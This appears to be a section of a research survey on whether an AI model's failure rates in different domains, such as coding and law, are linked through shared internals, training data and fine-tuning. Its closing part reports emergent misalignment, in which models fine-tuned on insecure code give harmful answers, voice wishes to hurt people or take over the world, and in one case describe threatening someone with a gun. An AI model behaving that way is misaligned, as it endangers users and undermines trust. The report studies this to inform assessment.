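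Even within a single subject, a problem's difficulty can also depend on its language. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave 102 models the same 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages. The rank correlation of problem difficulty was 0.72 between German and Russian but only 0.19 between French and Telugu. A problem that is easy for models in French may therefore be hard in Telugu, although both versions would count as mathematics.

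The subject boundaries in MMLU look weak by comparison. In Paquin and Jain's sample, 22% of the 50 models with the best overall scores were not among the top 50 in STEM. Ranking the models on random groups of subjects of a similar size also left out about 22%, so the STEM result does not by itself suggest a separate STEM ability.

The MMLU subjects closest to coding and law don't form two uniform groups either. The table shows Takayama and Shimizu's results for seven of them.

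| Subject | Typical discrepancy from one ability | Questions with zero discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| High-school computer science | 0.091 | 23% |
| Computer security | 0.086 | 21% |
| College computer science | 0.120 | 32% |
| Machine learning | 0.148 | 46% |
| Jurisprudence | 0.091 | 9% |
| International law | 0.093 | 20% |
| Professional law | 0.128 | 43% |

By these measures, professional law is more like college computer science than like jurisprudence, which adds to the earlier evidence that legal tests don't all behave alike. The similarity doesn't mean that professional law and computer science use the same ability, since each subject was analyzed separately. The computer science questions test knowledge rather than the ability to write programs.

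Domain labels such as coding and law are therefore a poor guide to the divisions found so far, which follow question type, refusal behaviour and language at least as clearly as subject. None of these studies compared coding and legal tasks directly, so the two could still require partly separate abilities. But an assessor has no good reason to assume that tasks under one label share an ability, or that tasks under different labels require different ones.

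## Do different domains rely on the same parts of a network?

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues justify treating domains as independent partly by saying that coding and law use largely separate representations. Test scores can't show whether this is true, because very different internal arrangements can produce the same scores. But some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so researchers can examine what happens inside those models as they run.

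A language model processes text through a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one part of the text to another, and neurons, which each compute one number. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons in each. To find out whether domains share parts, researchers can train a detector to predict wrong answers from a model's internal activity in one domain, then test it in another. They can also disable or alter parts of the network and see which domains the model gets worse at, or trace what a part does during different tasks.

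### Detectors of wrong answers

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict when it will hallucinate (give a plausible but false answer). In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested whether neurons that predict hallucination in one domain also predict it in others. They asked five open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) 1,000 questions in each of six domains and labelled every answer right or wrong. For each model and domain, they trained a detector that uses a small set of neurons, then tested it on all six domains.

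They scored the detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a detector that tends to give right answers the higher warning scores falls below 0.5.

| Domain | Task | Detector trained on this domain | Average of detectors trained on the other five |
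|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Trivia questions | 0.861 | 0.536 |
| Law | Choosing what a court held | 0.796 | 0.597 |
| Finance | Classifying the tone of news | 0.811 | 0.568 |
| Science | School science questions | 0.802 | 0.590 |
| Morality | Judging everyday behaviour | 0.846 | 0.574 |
| Code | Spotting security flaws | 0.585 | 0.515 |

Overall, detectors scored 0.783 in their own domain and 0.563 in others, a gap of 0.220. The gap was smallest in Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.160, and largest in Phi-3.5-mini, at 0.294. There was no clear trend with model size, but all five models are far smaller than the leading ones.

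This is one of the few studies of its kind to include both code and law, but it provides little evidence about how the two relate. Detectors trained on law scored 0.517 on code, and detectors trained on code scored 0.507 on law. The code detectors scored only 0.585 even on code, so they had hardly any signal to transfer.

Detectors transferred best between law and science, averaging 0.698 from law to science and 0.722 from science to law. In Mistral 7B, the transfer was nearly complete. The law detector scored 0.873 on science, compared with 0.929 for the science detector, and the science detector scored 0.845 on law, compared with 0.862 for the law detector. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because both domains need structured logical reasoning. A simpler explanation is that in both tests the model picks from several written-out answers, which it doesn't do in the other four.

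On moral questions, some detectors did much worse than guessing. In Nemotron-Mini 4B, the code detector scored 0.210. In Phi-3.5-mini, the law detector scored 0.256 and the science detector 0.332. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that neurons that predict errors in one domain can predict correct answers in another. But the code and moral tests each have only two possible answers. If a model's mistakes on code were mostly "yes" and its mistakes on moral questions mostly "no", a detector that had only learned to recognise "yes" would rank the moral answers backwards.

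Surface features like this can reverse a detector's answers. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a detector that saw only the wording of statements learned to separate true from false claims that one number is larger than another, but it scored 0.00 on claims that one number is smaller. The second domain can still have a usable signal when a detector scores below chance on it. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports detectors that scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on a new set of questions, although detectors retrained on that set reached 0.99.

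### Different neurons, same signal

Two detectors can use different neurons and still detect the same thing. The training method favours detectors that use few neurons, so when several neurons are active together, it keeps one of them more or less arbitrarily. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained a detector on the same domain with a different random seed, the old and new sets shared on average only 47% of their combined neurons.

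Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, examined this problem in Google's Gemma 3 4B. Of the 22 neurons their detectors selected, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. The detectors for biomedical questions and for questions from web searches shared no neurons, yet the biomedical detector scored 0.646 on the web questions and the web detector scored 0.809 on the biomedical ones. Each of the three detectors did better than guessing on the other two datasets. But all three datasets consist of factual questions with short answers, so the domains were more alike than code and law.

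Training a detector on one domain at a time can also miss a signal that several domains share. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained detectors to tell true statements from false ones in Llama 3.3 70B. Detectors trained on just one of five domains (definitions, facts, logic, fiction or ethics) worked well on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 at recognising when the model had changed its answer to agree with the user. A detector trained on every kind of data worked well on all of them, so there was a common signal that the separate detectors had missed. Vaddi and Vaddi didn't train a detector on several domains at once, so their results can't rule out a common signal.

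Whether detectors transfer also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that detectors of correct answers kept 81% of their advantage over guessing when applied to new datasets in Llama, but lost all of it in Gemma and Qwen.

A detector that transfers between domains may be detecting the model's confidence rather than whether its answer is correct. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) looked at answers that models had misjudged, either by accepting a wrong answer or by rejecting a right one. It tested detectors based on mathematics and film questions on two other benchmarks. In all 16 comparisons, the detectors of self-judgement did better than guessing and the detectors of actual correctness did worse. Transfer between law and science could therefore mean that a model is unsure in a similar way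 in both, even if it makes mistakes for different reasons.

The neurons in these detectors may not cause the errors. Vaddi and Vaddi switched off the selected neurons in three models, and the hallucination rate changed by 0.19 percentage points, which is well within chance. Their detectors show where signs of an error appear, which may not be where the error started.

### Disabling neurons

Some parts of a network are necessary for every domain. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) searched 21 models for the smallest set of neurons whose removal would cripple them. In some models, three were enough. Without their critical neurons, models scored zero on tests of knowledge, reasoning, code and mathematics.

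In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for more specialised neurons. They used three legal tests and tests of mathematics, medicine, physical common sense and translation. For each test, they estimated how much every neuron contributed to the correct answers, then switched off the top 0.5%. In most cases the score on that test fell almost to zero, while switching off the same number of random neurons usually lowered it far less.

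In three of the seven models, scores on the other tests were mostly unaffected. In the two Qwen3 models, scores collapsed on almost every test, even those that had not been used to choose the neurons. The number of neurons in the top 0.5% for all seven tests ranged from none in GPT-OSS-20B to 2,055 out of 5,570 in Llama 3.1 8B. When Onami and colleagues left these common neurons switched on, the damage was mostly limited to the test they had used to choose the rest. This is evidence that specialised neurons exist, but a model in normal use also depends on the common neurons.

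The scores fell too far for lost knowledge to be the only cause. The common-sense test offers two options, so a model that guessed between them would get about half the questions right. Scores near zero suggest that the models with neurons switched off no longer gave usable answers. Gemma 4 E4B scored below 1% on this test even with no neurons switched off. Some of the "legal" neurons may therefore help a model answer in the format that a legal test requires.

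Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by making smaller changes to larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 short tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They paired each problem with a nearly identical one that had a different answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each task, they found the 0.1% of neurons whose differences in value between the paired problems did most to change the answer. They then set those neurons to the values they would have on the other problem in the pair.

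The best evidence so far that large models have specialised parts comes from Han and colleagues. Pairs of tasks from the same domain shared an average of 12.9% of their combined top neurons, compared with 3.0% for pairs from different domains. When the researchers changed the top neurons for one task, accuracy fell by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain but by only 2.5% on tasks in other domains.

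Han and colleagues' results are weaker evidence that coding and law are separate, because they put mathematics, logic and code in one domain and had no legal tasks. Their method also can't detect neurons that do the same thing in both versions of a problem, such as recognising that it is an addition, because swapping two equal values changes nothing. They kept only problems that a model answered correctly in both versions, so they identified neurons that support success, which aren't necessarily the ones responsible for failures. And although the overlap between domains was only 3.0%, that is about sixty times the overlap expected between two random selections of that size.

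### Experts inside a model

Many recent models use a design called a mixture of experts. Each layer contains many small sub-networks, the experts, and a router sends each piece of text to a few of them. Researchers disagree about whether individual experts specialize in whole domains, such as code or law. *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (Do, Le and Tran, 2026) reports domain-specific experts in ten models. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) argues that experts do much narrower jobs, often within one domain. For example, one expert in the model OLMoE handles patent and legal citations.

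In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ranked the neurons inside the experts of six models by how much they contributed while the model processed chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text or code, and kept the top 6.25% for each domain. Lists from two samples of text in the same domain overlapped by 58% to 74%. Lists from different domains overlapped by 15% to 24%, compared with about 6% by chance. Most experts contained top neurons for several domains, but when an expert had unusually many for one domain, the router tended to send it more text from that domain.

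Zhou and colleagues divided their text into nine groups by domain and format. On average, only 28% to 40% of a group's top neurons were important for that group alone. The rest were also important for at least one other group, although that group sometimes covered the same subject in another format.

Format alone made a large difference. For the same kind of content, the lists for multiple-choice questions and for free text overlapped by only 35% on average, while the lists for two samples in the same format overlapped by more than 60%. Comparing a multiple-choice law test with a free-text coding test could therefore make law and coding look more separate than they are. Format could also explain why law and science looked so similar with Vaddi and Vaddi's detectors.

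### Shared parts can do different jobs

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) traced attention heads through 17 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's opposite. Some heads produce a description of the task. When the researchers translated one head's output into words, they got "cities" for questions about capitals and "companies" for questions about who makes a product. On average, 73% of these heads for a given task were the same whether the prompt contained instructions or examples. Similar tasks shared many of these heads, and unrelated tasks often used different ones.

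These heads help later heads retrieve the answer. Prompts that led to wrong answers activated them less, and strengthening their activity corrected some of the errors. A misleading example in the prompt could also activate the heads for the wrong task. In one case, the model named a product's country instead of its maker. An early stage that identifies the task can therefore cause errors in later stages. The heads accounted for between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task.

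Two tasks can use the same head but depend on different activity in it. When Yang and colleagues copied in the heads' activity from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, it didn't help the model name the capital the way activity from the capital-naming task did. So a head could have a fault in how it represents capitals and still work properly on tasks about companies.

Altering a whole network also affects some tasks more than others. The weights in each layer amplify some patterns of activity more than others. In *Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles and Selective Task Performance*, Luan, Xu and Xu (2026) exaggerated or reduced these differences in five open models, without retraining them, and measured the effect on 118 subtasks and several other tests.

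Llama 3.1 8B got worse on all four groups of subtasks at the strongest exaggeration. A moderate reduction raised its score on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, from 32% to 55%, but lowered its average on the exam questions in MMLU-Pro from 45% to 32%. The GSM8K instructions told the model not to write out its reasoning, so the reduction may have changed how it answered more than how well it could calculate.

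Luan and colleagues tried to explain the changes across all 118 subtasks with three abilities: factual knowledge, language understanding and deductive reasoning. These accounted for only 26% of the variance. The rest came from noise and effects specific to particular tasks.

### From shared parts to correlated failure rates

None of these experiments measures how well a model's failure rate in coding predicts its failure rate in law. A detector distinguishes right from wrong answers within one model, and its AUROC doesn't depend on how many of the answers are wrong. In the earlier example of models A, B and C, detectors could fail to transfer between coding and law in all three, even though the failure rates in the two domains correlate at 0.99.

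Failures can also have the same cause but look different by the time a detector finds them. A model might write faulty code because it misread one long request, and cite the wrong statute because it misread another. The neurons active while it wrote the two answers could be completely different.

A simple model shows how much an early stage can matter. Suppose that every task first goes through a common stage, such as understanding the request, which works with probability s. A separate coding stage then works with probability c, or a separate legal stage with probability l. The success rates are sc in coding and sl in law. If the assessor's beliefs about s, c and l are independent, the covariance between the two success rates is

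$$\mathrm{Cov}(sc,\ sl)=E[c]\,E[l]\,\mathrm{Var}(s)$$

If the assessor expects each of the three stages to work 85% of the time, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the two success rates have a correlation of 0.50, and so do the two failure rates. Even if the coding and legal stages share no neurons, the assessor should still lower their estimate for law after seeing poor results in coding.

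Now suppose the assessor expects the common stage to work 99% of the time, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The correlation falls to about 0.01, although the network has the same design. The correlation depends on how uncertain the assessor is about the quality of the common stage, not on how many neurons the stage contains.

The formula also assumes that the assessor's beliefs about the coding and legal stages are independent. If good coding stages tend to come with good legal stages, as they probably do when one developer trained both, the correlation will be higher than the common stage alone would make it.

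Once the assessor knows both failure rates, the common stage no longer links the outcomes of tasks in fresh sessions. It matters again when a developer changes the model, because one change can affect both domains. Researchers could measure this link directly with experiments like those of Luan and colleagues, making many small changes to a network and recording the failure rates in coding and law after each one. The correlation between the two rates would show whether such changes usually help or harm both domains together, which counting the neurons the domains share can't do.

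## How does shared training data link domains?

Developers often change a model's training data between versions, and a single change can affect its failure rates in both coding and law. Training usually begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Developers then fine-tune the model, or train it further on a much smaller set of examples, and many also use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues argue that coding and law draw on largely separate training data. Experiments at all three stages have found that training on data from one domain sometimes improves and sometimes worsens performance in others, but very few of these experiments include law.

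### When shared data produces a correlation

A finished model has only one training corpus and one failure rate per domain. Even if it learned Python and contract law from the same pages, we can't calculate a correlation between its two failure rates, because neither varies.

The training corpus can differ between developers or between versions of one model. Even when the corpus is known, an assessor can be unsure how it affected the model. Suppose a developer announces that its corpus ends in 2024, and some Python libraries and statutes have changed since then. The assessor doesn't know how well the model handles such changes. If the model keeps calling Python functions that no longer exist, the assessor should also expect it to cite repealed laws more often than they had first assumed.

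Gaps like this one, mistakes that many websites copy from each other, and explanations that are useful for several kinds of task all make failure rates in different domains tend to rise or fall together. Competition for space in the training data tends to lower one domain's failure rate while raising another's. Developers usually decide in advance how many tokens (words or parts of words) a model will train on. The shares of the sources then have to add up to one, as *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) points out, so more code means less of something else.

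Both kinds of link can operate on the same models. Take an invented case in which all training text is either code or legal text, code helps only with coding, and legal text helps only with law. Each failure rate falls in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of relevant text. Let T be the total amount of text and s the share of code, which averages one half and is unrelated to T. If s varies only a little, the correlation between the two failure rates across models is approximately

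$$r=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\ln T)-4\,\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\mathrm{Var}(\ln T)+4\,\mathrm{Var}(s)}$$

Suppose that ln T has a standard deviation of 0.5, so models typically differ from the average amount of training text by a factor of about 1.6, and that s has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The correlation between the two domains is then 0.72, about as high as on real leaderboards, even though no text helps both domains. Among models that all train on the same amount of text, the correlation is −1.

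Scores in two domains could therefore be positively correlated across a leaderboard but negatively correlated across versions from one developer. Someone assessing an unfamiliar model needs the correlation across developers, while a developer who has just changed the training mixture needs the correlation across mixtures, which could be much lower or even negative.

### Tracing answers back to documents

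In the invented case, no document helps both domains. To find out whether real documents do, researchers can estimate how much each one contributed to an answer. The exact way would be to retrain the model without that document, but nobody can afford to do this millions of times. Influence functions approximate the result. If f is the log probability of the answer, the influence of document x is

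$$I_f(x)=-\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(x,\theta)$$

Here θ is the model's parameters and L is the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the document. The two gradients, marked ∇, are the directions in which small changes to the parameters would most increase f and L. H describes how the total loss curves around the current parameters. A positive influence means that giving the document more weight in training should make the answer more likely.

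Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They took five million documents from the pretraining corpus and estimated how much each one influenced each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The mathematical questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations. Each model was given two of these three tasks.

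Documents that helped with one slope question tended to help with the others. For factual questions, the models mostly relied on different documents each time. In the smaller model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7% of the mathematical ones. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learned procedures from documents that demonstrate them, rather than simply looking up the answers.

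But the scores for different mathematical tasks were mostly uncorrelated. A document's influence on slope questions was a poor predictor of its influence on linear equations, even though both are school mathematics.

These scores bear directly on correlated failures. If many models were each trained on the same number of randomly selected documents, each document would, to a first approximation, add its own influence to the log probability of an answer. The correlation between two answers' log probabilities across those models would then equal the correlation between their influence scores. Random differences in which pages a developer collected would therefore hardly link two mathematical tasks, and would probably link coding and law even less.

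In practice, however, developers add or drop whole sources and apply new filters to everything they collect, so corpora don't differ page by page at random. If a source contains some pages that help with coding and others that help with law, dropping it would hurt both domains even if no single page helped with both.

Some documents do help across domains. Ruis and colleagues found that pages from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, appeared among the most influential documents for the mathematical questions about ten times as often as expected from their share of the corpus. Other code sources appeared about twice as often as expected. Seven of the documents that ranked highly for slope questions contained code that calculates a slope. But code sources were also over-represented among the documents that made the right answers less likely, so the rankings don't show whether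 more code would help overall. The rankings also cover only a sample of the corpus, so a more influential document could lie outside it.

Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, found similar effects in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3 8B on 100,000 mathematical and 75,000 coding examples. Examples from the same domain helped most, but many from each set also helped in the other domain. Difficult mathematics problems helped coding more than easy ones did.

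Kou and colleagues then replaced the easy mathematics problems in another training set with hard ones, and the hard coding tasks with easy ones. A Qwen model trained on the new set scored 20% instead of 10% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 35.3% instead of 33.8% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. That is three more competition problems out of 30 and about six more programming tasks out of 400, so chance could explain much of the improvement. They also analyzed only examples with positive influence, so they couldn't identify examples from one domain that harm the other.

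The form of an answer may carry over between domains more than any skill does. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote the questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false, lettered choices, or structured data. They then measured whether training on two sets of questions would push a model's parameters in similar directions, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The similarity was about 0.4 for different benchmarks in the same kind of format, and about 0 for the same benchmark in two different kinds of format.

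Kim and colleagues tested a simpler measure than the influence functions used in the other two studies, so their result doesn't overturn either one. It is a bigger problem for Kou and colleagues, because the mathematics examples that helped coding most were written in symbols, much like code. It is less of a problem for Ruis and colleagues, who had repeated their analysis with questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning, and mostly found no correlation.

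A link that comes from the answer format would still matter to an assessor. If fine-tuning teaches a model to answer reliably with a single letter, its scores could rise on multiple-choice exams in both law and computer science, even if it learned nothing about either subject. Scores on those exams would be correlated, but the correlation wouldn't extend to drafting contracts or writing programs.

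### Adding and removing whole sources

Researchers can also train models on different mixtures and compare the results, which avoids having to approximate influence. In *MobileLLM-R1*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch, leaving out one data source at a time, and measured how well each model predicted selected texts about code, mathematics and general knowledge. Leaving out FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, worsened predictions the most in all three domains. A collection of code helped with mathematics as well as code, but neither code nor mathematics data helped much with general knowledge.

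A source that improves all three domains is a common cause that makes performance in them rise together. But the choice of test texts made this result more likely. Zhao, Chang and colleagues chose them with the help of a classifier built for FineWeb-Edu, and three of the sources supplied texts to all three test sets. The experiment also measured how well models predict text, not how often they fail tasks.

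Training text that isn't about any subject can still help a model in several domains. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found that training first on abstract, rule-generated data improved later training on ordinary language, code and mathematics.

The effects of code are more disputed. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) found that a 2.6-billion-parameter model trained on both code and ordinary text did better on most reasoning tasks than models trained on ordinary text alone, even one with 13 billion parameters. According to *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2026), the earlier study also found that mixing code and text improved legal reasoning. This is rare direct evidence that training on code could reduce failures in law, though the models may also have differed in other ways.

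Petty (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, compared two sets of models to separate the effect of adding code from the effect of removing text. In one set, the total amount of training data stayed the same, so code replaced ordinary text. In the other, the amount of ordinary text stayed the same and code was added to it. More code improved performance in mathematics and on tasks with structured answers, but could make models worse at tasks that depend on grammar, word forms or knowledge of the world.

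Zhao, Fang and colleagues tested the claim about reasoning on a much larger corpus of about 10 trillion tokens. They removed either standalone programs or mathematics and replaced what they removed with more of the remaining data. Models trained with the programs were better at programming but 14% worse on mathematics benchmarks than models trained without them. They did worse mainly on difficult problems, with little change on the school mathematics in GSM8K.

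If programs made up 20% of the corpus, removing them would make room for 25% more of every other source, including mathematics. The extra mathematics could explain the whole difference, so this doesn't mean that reading code makes a model worse at mathematics. Zhao, Fang and colleagues describe their results as effects of substitution under a fixed budget, which is what matters when a developer changes the mixture without training for longer.

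In both versions of the corpus, they kept documents that mix code with explanations, such as worked examples in finance or science. They argue that these documents, rather than programs on their own, are the main source of the reasoning improvements that others attributed to code. Mixed documents are hard to assign to a single domain, so a corpus with separate folders for code and text could still have much of its useful code in the text folder.

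Including mathematics in the training data improved results on competitive programming by up to 37% but lowered results on tests of reasoning about code by up to 17%.

Developers can improve a model's skill in a domain without giving that domain more of the training data, by using better text. When Zhao, Fang and colleagues used more highly structured mathematics documents without increasing the total amount of mathematics, performance on difficult mathematics improved substantially and programming performance fell by only about 1%.

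### The correlation when only the data varies

Most of these experiments compare only a few mixtures, too few to calculate a correlation between domains. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) comes closer. The researchers ranked web pages by their similarity to the questions in one benchmark and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the top 10%. They did this for each of ten benchmarks and then for all ten together. The models had the same size and amount of training, so only the selection of pages differed. The table shows how five of the eleven models scored on four benchmarks: HellaSwag (everyday plausibility), TriviaQA (trivia), MMLU (exam questions) and ARC-Challenge (school science).

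| Pages chosen to match | HellaSwag | TriviaQA | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 61.5% | 15.6% | 28.7% | 40.3% |
| TriviaQA | 50.4% | 48.8% | 42.2% | 43.7% |
| MMLU | 50.8% | 25.3% | 53.0% | 47.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 58.1% | 25.3% | 48.4% | 51.4% |
| All ten benchmarks | 59.9% | 40.4% | 48.9% | 49.7% |

Across the ten models each trained for a single benchmark, published scores on MMLU and ARC-Challenge have a correlation of 0.88. Scores on HellaSwag and TriviaQA have a correlation of −0.81, which hardly changes without the two models trained for those benchmarks. HellaSwag and MMLU scores are almost uncorrelated, at −0.10. With only ten models, the exact values are uncertain, but the contrast between these pairs is clear. Nearly all correlations between benchmarks on leaderboards are positive, and differences in model size and total training must contribute to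 that.

Such a strict selection exaggerates the conflict, because developers of general-purpose models want good results on many tasks. The model trained on pages selected for all ten benchmarks ranked between first and fourth on each. But selecting pages that resemble those on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, lowered the average score on the ten benchmarks, none of which tests coding, from 56.0% to 52.3%. Selecting pages that resemble a set of mathematics exercises raised the average from 56.0% to 60.4%.

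The effect of code can differ even between tests of the same general kind. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) trained models on mixtures containing 25%, 35% or 45% code. In 1-billion-parameter models, the share of code correlated at −0.94 with scores on HellaSwag but at 0.51 with scores on SIQA, which tests common sense about social situations. If each figure comes from only three mixtures, a correlation as strong as −0.94 would appear by chance about 22% of the time. According to the paper, conclusions from small models also may not hold for larger ones.

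A larger experiment could measure the link between coding and law directly. In *LinMix*, Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026) trained 512 small models on random mixtures of 40 sources, including 15 programming languages. Almost every source in each mixture was either absent or at its maximum share, which makes it easy to estimate how much each source raises or lowers a given benchmark score. The recommended mixtures had less code and mathematics for HellaSwag, more code for MBPP (short Python problems), and more mathematics and science for GSM8K.

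Baniecki and colleagues then trained larger models, with 4 billion parameters, on the recommended mixtures. Scores rose from 30% to 44% on MBPP and from 21% to 34% on GSM8K, compared with a model trained on the sources' natural proportions. They trained only one model per mixture, and in their main results they report each model's scores only on its target and one related benchmark. Any harm to performance in other domains therefore has to be inferred from the recommendations.

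The reasoning about documents applies to sources too. If many models train on random mixtures of sources, the correlation between two benchmark scores depends on whether the same sources raise or lower both. Researchers could also test the 512 small models on a legal benchmark, with little extra compute, and calculate how strongly changes in the mixture link legal and coding scores. Models this small might be too weak to answer legal questions, but Baniecki and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the probability a model assigns to the correct answer.

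Developers often change their data mixtures. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) report in *Olmix* that the Allen Institute for AI repeatedly added, removed, revised and divided data sources while building three generations of its Olmo models. They tested a shortcut that recalculates the relative proportions of only the sources affected by an update and keeps those of the other sources fixed. Over five updates, it achieved 95% of the improvement from recalculating all the proportions.

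Their analysis predicts that the shortcut will work well if the changed and unchanged sources mostly affect different tasks. The 95% figure is therefore some evidence that the effects of different sources are fairly separate, although the shortcut would also work if the best proportions had hardly changed. In each case, Chen and colleagues chose the mixture with the best average over 52 tasks. A developer who does this may accept worse results in one domain for better results in others, so from one version to the next, failure rates could rise in some domains and fall in others.

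### Reinforcement learning in one domain

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever led to a correct answer. The method works best when software can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. Researchers can train a model on one domain and test it on others to see whether the failure rates change together.

Training in one domain sometimes improves results in many others. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on algorithmic puzzles improved results by 29% in algebra and 22% in geometry. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) trained a Qwen model to solve mathematics problems using code. The model also got better at questions in physics, biology, business and philosophy, apparently because it had learned when and how to use code as a tool. A legal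 assistant that searches databases might benefit from training on code in the same way, but the study didn't test this.

Some domains gain much less than others from training in a different domain. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that training on other domains clearly improved performance in mathematics, code and science, but did little for logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables. Even in mathematics and code, scores rose more readily on the easier tests. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), models scored about 97% on a logic test after training on logic, but only about 30% after training on mathematics or science.

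Both studies suggest that pretraining explains the difference. If the corpus contained plenty of mathematics, practice in another domain can teach the model to use what it already learned, but it has less to draw on for logic puzzles if the corpus contained few of them. This explanation is plausible but hard to test without access to the corpus. If it is right, how much training on code improves a model's legal work would depend on how much law the model learned in pretraining, so the link between the two domains would differ between models.

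Training on one domain can also harm performance in another. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics improved puzzle solving but often made models worse at coding. This seems to conflict with the finding that training on other domains improves coding. The starting model may partly explain the difference. In the same study, training on code improved performance in most other domains when the model had already been trained to follow instructions, but the results were different for a model that had only been pretrained.

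The order in which a model trains on two domains can determine whether one raises or lowers its score in the other. In *When Domains Interact*, models that trained on science and then on mathematics scored 12.9 points lower in science than models that trained on science alone. Models that trained on mathematics first scored 2.5 points higher than the science-only models. An assessor who knew which data a developer had used, but not the order, could not tell whether the mathematics training had raised or lowered the science score.

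*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning* reports that training on all domains together worked as well as or better than training on each one separately. Developers who train this way will probably see failure rates fall in several domains at once, even where training on one domain does little to improve another. None of these five studies reports results for law.

### Narrow fine-tuning that spreads

Emergent misalignment is a striking case of training in one domain affecting others. Researchers first described it in 2025, after fine-tuning GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code and sometimes expressed a wish to hurt people or take over the world, though the training examples contained neither.

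Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code, to subtract any damage that fine-tuning does in general. They then had both copies complete 240 sentences about topics such as deception, violence and power. When completing a sentence about a betrayal of trust, the copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

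The effect was strong in GPT-4o but uncommon in the open models. Only two of the 12, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned in both training runs, and a few others did in one. Larger models tended to be more severely affected, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity.

One set of training examples can be a common cause of failures in domains with no obvious connection. This matters to an assessor who doesn't know how the developer fine-tuned the model. In an invented example, the assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that fine-tuning introduced such a fault. Without the fault, the model writes insecure code in 10% of tasks and gives dangerous medical advice in 5%. With it, those rates are 50% and 25%. If the assessor sees the model write insecure code in one task, the probability of the fault rises from 5% to 21%, and the expected rate of dangerous medical advice rises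 from 6% to 9%.

To test whether susceptibility is a stable property of a model, Schreiber and Goldstein also fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice. All of them became more misaligned on the sentence test. This is less surprising than the results for code, because bad medical advice is close to the questions about harm and safety. TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, gives a fairer comparison. Six models became less truthful on it after both kinds of training, four after neither, and two after only one.

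The two kinds of training gave the same result in 10 of 12 models, when chance would produce about six matches. The p-value is 0.072, which is suggestive but above the usual threshold of 0.05. Several models come from the same families, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from 12 independent models. Model size could also explain part of the agreement, because larger models lost more truthfulness after the medical training. Schreiber and Goldstein made the comparison only for TruthfulQA, so it doesn't show that the same models become violent or deceptive after both kinds of training.

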